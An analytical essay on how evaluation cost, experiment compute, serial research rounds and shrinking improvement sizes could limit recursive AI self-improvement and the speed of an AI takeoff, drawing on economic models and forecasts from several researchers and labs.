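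Sengupta adds a safeguard because editing an agent can also change the kind of results it produces. His rule subtracts a penalty from the lower confidence bound on the gain, based on how far the edit has shifted the distribution of scores. When the evidence is inconclusive, the loop keeps the old version, and Sengupta acknowledges that it might do so indefinitely.

To avoid losing good work in the meantime, his design separates changes to the agent from the agent's answers. If a rejected version of the harness writes the best solution to a coding task, the system keeps that solution, and it may try the harness again in a later round. Choosing a harness requires much stronger evidence than choosing a solution, because a wrong choice of harness affects every later task instead of just one.

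## What evaluation cost does to takeoff speed

Economists who study AI progress treat research as a production process in which a lab combines people and computing power to make better algorithms. Their models usually include experiments as an input but leave out noise, so a lab that runs an experiment learns the answer with certainty. Adding the cost of testing changes some of their conclusions about takeoff speed.

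### Around the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to a lab's research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its effect rises when its cause rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of people and chips.

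Two links in the loop have usable estimates. The compute needed to train a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year, and research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so 1 percent more research effort seems to yield about 1 percent more efficiency. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, so a 1 percent gain adds about 0.065. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 percent (1/0.065).

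The remaining link, from capability to research effort, is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas early 2025 studies had found no clear gain. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high and that the return per point has been rising.

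The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold progress a year when the stages after pretraining are included. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The calculation therefore doesn't show whether the loop already sustains itself.

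Experiments enter the model through the link from capability to research effort. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers running on inference compute (the computing power for running trained models) and experiment compute. If a lab spends its money efficiently, the return to capability equals the percentage increase in AI researchers that an extra point is worth, times the share of research spending that goes to running them. Cunningham and colleagues derive an increase of 15 to 30 percent per point from work published in 2023. At 30 percent, a lab would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold. At 15 percent, even the whole budget would fall just short. A lab that spends most of its research budget on experiments would therefore miss the threshold, however capable its models were.

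No lab has published that share. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

As AI researchers become cheap, a lab may be able to think harder and run fewer experiments, or it may find that every new idea still needs a test, so that experiments take up more and more of the budget. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, a lab can largely replace experiments with thinking, and below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress.

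Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 firm-years of spending data for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes.

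Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the models a lab is about to release, and those models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more thinking yields no progress without more experiments. They argue that a software-only explosion would then require research to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

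Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always spent a third as much on it as on training. That assumption determines the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

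Small experiments could resolve the disagreement. If a lab could learn as much from runs a thousandth the size of its frontier model, it could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the compute needed per experiment still grows with the frontier model. The bottleneck eases only if researchers keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Stand-ins that use less compute face the same requirement in an improvement loop.

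Later models mostly omit this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that an explosion requires AI to take over more kinds of research task while each unit of compute also supports more automated research. Either kind of progress alone eventually stalls. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the paper's simulation draws, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. But the model's compute only runs AI researchers, and the paper explicitly leaves out experiment bottlenecks, so adding one would lower the 49 percent.

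### Progress on a fixed testing budget

A simple formula shows how testing could limit an improvement loop. Suppose a loop confirms every change before keeping it, and that a budget of *B* dollars a month pays for its tests. Let *h* be the hit rate, δ the effect size and *c* the cost of an attempt. Then

progress per month = *h* × *B* × δ³ / (*c* × *q*)

where *q* is a constant that depends on the error rates and the pass rate. For unpaired tests at 80 percent power and a pass rate near 50 percent, *q* is about 9.8. This is an illustration, since nobody has fitted such a formula to a real lab. It also assumes that ideas are free and plentiful.

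If a self-improvement loop spends $10 million a month on evaluation, and 3 percent of the changes it tests improve its score by one point each, it gains about 1.7 points a month when each benchmark attempt costs $1.84. At MLE-bench's $73 an attempt, it gains about 0.04 points a month.

Suppose that computing gets twice as cheap, tasks get twice as long and effects shrink by 20 percent. If the cost of an attempt is proportional to its length, the cheaper computing and longer tasks cancel out, and the smaller effects cut progress roughly in half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) unless the hit rate or the budget doubles. If tasks stayed the same length, the cheaper computing would almost exactly offset the smaller effects. If cost grew with the square of task length, as it does when an agent rereads its whole history at every step, progress would fall to about a quarter of its original rate.

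A loop that keeps the best of several candidates depends less on effect size, as long as the average candidate does no harm. With ten candidates whose effects have a spread of 1 point, and measurement noise of 1.5 points, shrinking the effects by 20 percent reduces progress by about a third.

The table shows the rate of progress after a year as a share of the starting rate, with the same budget and hit rate. Effects are 20 percent smaller in every row. The last two rows use estimates of falling token prices and assume that token use grows in proportion to the tasks that models can complete.

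| Change over the year | Cost of an attempt | Loop that confirms every change | Loop that keeps the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing half the price, tasks twice as long | Unchanged | 51% | 68% |
| Tokens a fifth of the price, tasks 3.3 times as long | Falls by a third | 78% | 103% |
| Tokens 40% cheaper, tasks 3.3 times as long | Doubles | 26% | 34% |

The same shrinkage in the sizes of effects can leave progress unchanged or cut it by three quarters, depending on how fast tokens get cheaper and on the loop's rule for accepting changes.

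Budgets also grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If testing compute grew that fast and the compute needed for each attempt stayed the same, a loop that confirmed every change could keep its pace while effects shrank by a third each year. But in a software-only explosion, compute is fixed by definition, so a lab could test more only by making each test more efficient or by taking compute from other uses.

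### The limit on rounds

A self-improvement loop can't build on a result before it arrives, even with extra chips. If each round of proposing, training and testing takes 5 days, the loop completes 73 rounds a year. A 1 percent gain per round compounds to about a 2-fold improvement over the year, and a 5 percent gain to about a 35-fold improvement.

If efficiency already triples each year, a loop that gains 1 percent per round is slower than today's research, and one that gains 5 percent is about three times as fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster estimate of the present pace, a doubling every 4.5 months. By that estimate, a loop that gains 5 percent per round is only about twice as fast as today's research.

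Parallel tests can increase the gain per round. If five one-percent improvements pass in the same round and their effects add up, the loop can adopt all five. But if the loop adopts only the best candidate, testing more candidates has diminishing returns. In the selection formula, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles the expected gain, even with perfect measurement.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation, assuming that research returns stay at historical estimates and that neither compute nor data runs short. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. By the same arithmetic, the first doubling takes about 27 five-day rounds and needs a gain of about 2.6 percent in each. The ninth takes about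 15 days, or three rounds, and needs a gain of 26 percent in each. To keep to this schedule, a lab would have to find far larger gains in each round or make its rounds much shorter.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, generalises the point by comparing research to improving a robot factory. Productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to identify, install and test the improvements, probably several times over. Experiments also have a serial depth because some computations must wait for earlier ones, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten the experiments.

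Trammell then asks how quickly research improves a lab's ability to divide up its work. If that ability grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecast of an explosion holds. If it grows more slowly than their number but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but later. If it grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time and measuring the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

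The philosopher Toby Ord reaches a related result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time needed to go around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Tests on longer tasks push the generation time up.

Growth can still be extremely fast when the number of rounds per year is fixed. Suppose the gain per round starts at 1 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each round, because each version is slightly better at research. With 73 rounds a year, the system improves about 26-fold in the first year and about 3,600-fold in the second. The limit on rounds rules out an infinite speed-up, but the effect on an economy or a government might be much the same.

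### Whether improvements are shrinking

The formula gives the most pessimistic result if effects shrink. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that the same proportional gain in algorithms has taken about three times as much research effort each year as the year before. If smaller effects explained all of this increase, and labs had confirmed every change, effects would have shrunk by about 31 percent a year. That is probably an upper limit, because larger experiments and more duplicated work among researchers also increase the effort needed.

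Some large improvements can happen only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, however, the estimated human effort needed for a 1 percent gain held steady as the record time halved. That evidence covers one small model and a narrow range.

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to developing AI, but that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. He says that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. If so, much of the work goes into improvements that are small and therefore expensive to confirm.

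Lambert also thinks that agents will struggle to improve many measures at once, as the best researchers do, and that thousands of similar agents will mostly repeat each other's ideas. Trammell agrees that today's models make correlated mistakes, but he expects developers to be able to train more varied ones. New copies can also start with all of a team's knowledge, so they should be easier to coordinate than people. Lambert concedes that automated engineering raises the rate and scale of experiments. That lowers the cost per attempt in the formula, so this part of his account weakens the case for a brake.

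### Better judgement and more code

An AI with good judgement could avoid testing most of the bad ideas. To raise the share of tested ideas that are real improvements from 3 to 6 percent, it would have to approve about 80 percent of real improvements for testing and only about 39 percent of the rest. If its scores for real improvements and worthless ideas followed similar bell curves, an AI this accurate would score the real improvement higher about four times in five when comparing one of each.

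Models appear to be developing such judgement. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans in 64 percent of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. These comparisons don't measure the hit rate directly, but they suggest that it could rise.

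Better judgement cannot offset shrinking effects for long, because a hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. Raising it from 3 to 100 percent multiplies progress by 33, but five successive 20 percent reductions in effect size divide it by 28, and a sixth would more than cancel the remaining gain. To keep ahead, a better researcher would have to find larger improvements as well as a higher proportion of real ones.

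Anthropic's case for acceleration rests partly on how much work its models do. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

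If testing already limits progress, eight times as much code just lengthens the queue of changes waiting to be tested. But much of a lab's code supports experiments by keeping chips busy, catching crashes and automating analysis. If that code doubled the share of runs that produced a usable result, it would double the effective testing budget. Anthropic's figures would be more informative if they included confirmed improvements per unit of experiment compute.

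### How much labs spend on testing

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 10 percent of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and the other 90 percent on experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Whitfill and Wu relied on a conflicting report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research. The two sources probably draw the line between research and training differently.

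Experiment compute also covers more than testing. It includes generating training data, which by some guesses takes about 20 percent of compute, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. It also includes exploratory runs, failed runs and training that only prepares a model for a test. Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody outside the labs knows how labs divide experiment compute among these uses.

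The effect of more expensive testing depends heavily on how much of the cost of an improvement goes to testing. If testing becomes three times as expensive and everything else stays the same, an improvement that originally spent 20 percent of its cost on testing becomes 40 percent more expensive, and progress on a fixed budget falls by 29 percent. If testing was originally 70 percent of the cost, progress falls by 58 percent. The speedrun includes both a low and a high share, since computing was under a tenth of the human contributors' costs and most of the agents' costs.

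The balance also depends on the kind of work. A change that makes a model run faster is easy to check by timing the model, but such gains are often limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already running at half the best possible speed can only get twice as fast. They call the likely result a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to verify and the remaining parts then limit overall progress.

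Post-training falls in between. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and most of these tasks can also serve as tests. But a change that improves one skill can damage others, so a lab also has to test many other skills for harm.

Pretraining changes are the hardest to test because runs can take three months or more, so developers have to rely on small trials. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. A self-improvement loop that tested only small models could therefore miss part of the benefit. Lambert adds that a lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a more useful model, so even a precise small test might favour the wrong change.

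Chan and colleagues suggest improving one model repeatedly through post-training instead of waiting for new pretraining runs. Evaluation cost would then slow the development of new generations of models more than it would slow improvements to an existing one.

### Data that nobody has yet

Some sceptics expect a shortage of data to slow self-improvement before a shortage of tests does. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, told Transformer that AI research depends on skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as designing experiments and running huge computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, so no model can train on it. Reed expects that recording it and learning how to use the recordings will lengthen a takeoff by several years.

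Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He says that a shortage of human experts slows their construction, and that building them too quickly produces "slop." Evaluators need the same experts to write long tasks, so the shortage would limit both training and testing.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replies that humans learn from far less data than AI does (a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours), so more efficient learning must be possible. An automated researcher could find a better learning method in digital work, where checking answers is easy, and then need only a little real-world data to confirm that the method carries over. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

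Davidson's argument is more convincing about training data than about testing. A model that learned a skill from ten examples would still have to attempt many tasks before anyone knew how reliably it performed.

### Why forecasts still differ

Many people who expect a fast takeoff believe feedback will outweigh these frictions. Davidson and Daniel Eth argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. In some scenarios, such as *AI 2027* (2025), AI transforms the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement.

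Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They think that compute might prevent an explosion if experiments must grow along with frontier models, but that nobody yet has the data to decide. They rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put the return to research effort in three areas of AI at between 1.2 and 1.9. A return above 1 means acceleration, but in two of the three areas the 90 percent interval extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better algorithms may have come from larger experiments.

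The strongest reply to the testing argument is that researchers had to distinguish real improvements from lucky ones throughout the period used to estimate the returns to research, and progress was still fast. If testing costs rose as ideas became harder to find, the estimated returns already reflect that increase. However, longer tasks could make testing require more compute than it did in the past, and a lab with a fixed stock of compute could no longer respond by running more tests every year.

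Professional forecasters have been less confident of a fast takeoff than people who write fast-takeoff scenarios. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he put some emphasis on "probably".

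Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, both researchers at METR, also conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities." In a note on METR's website that doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view, they list shortages of data, compute and experiments as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

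They are cautious because outsiders know little about experiments at the labs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly different amounts of labour and experiment compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they said that extra researchers would add little without extra compute, the compute needed for testing would be a plausible reason. A lab could check this by recording how many of its promising ideas were waiting to be tested.
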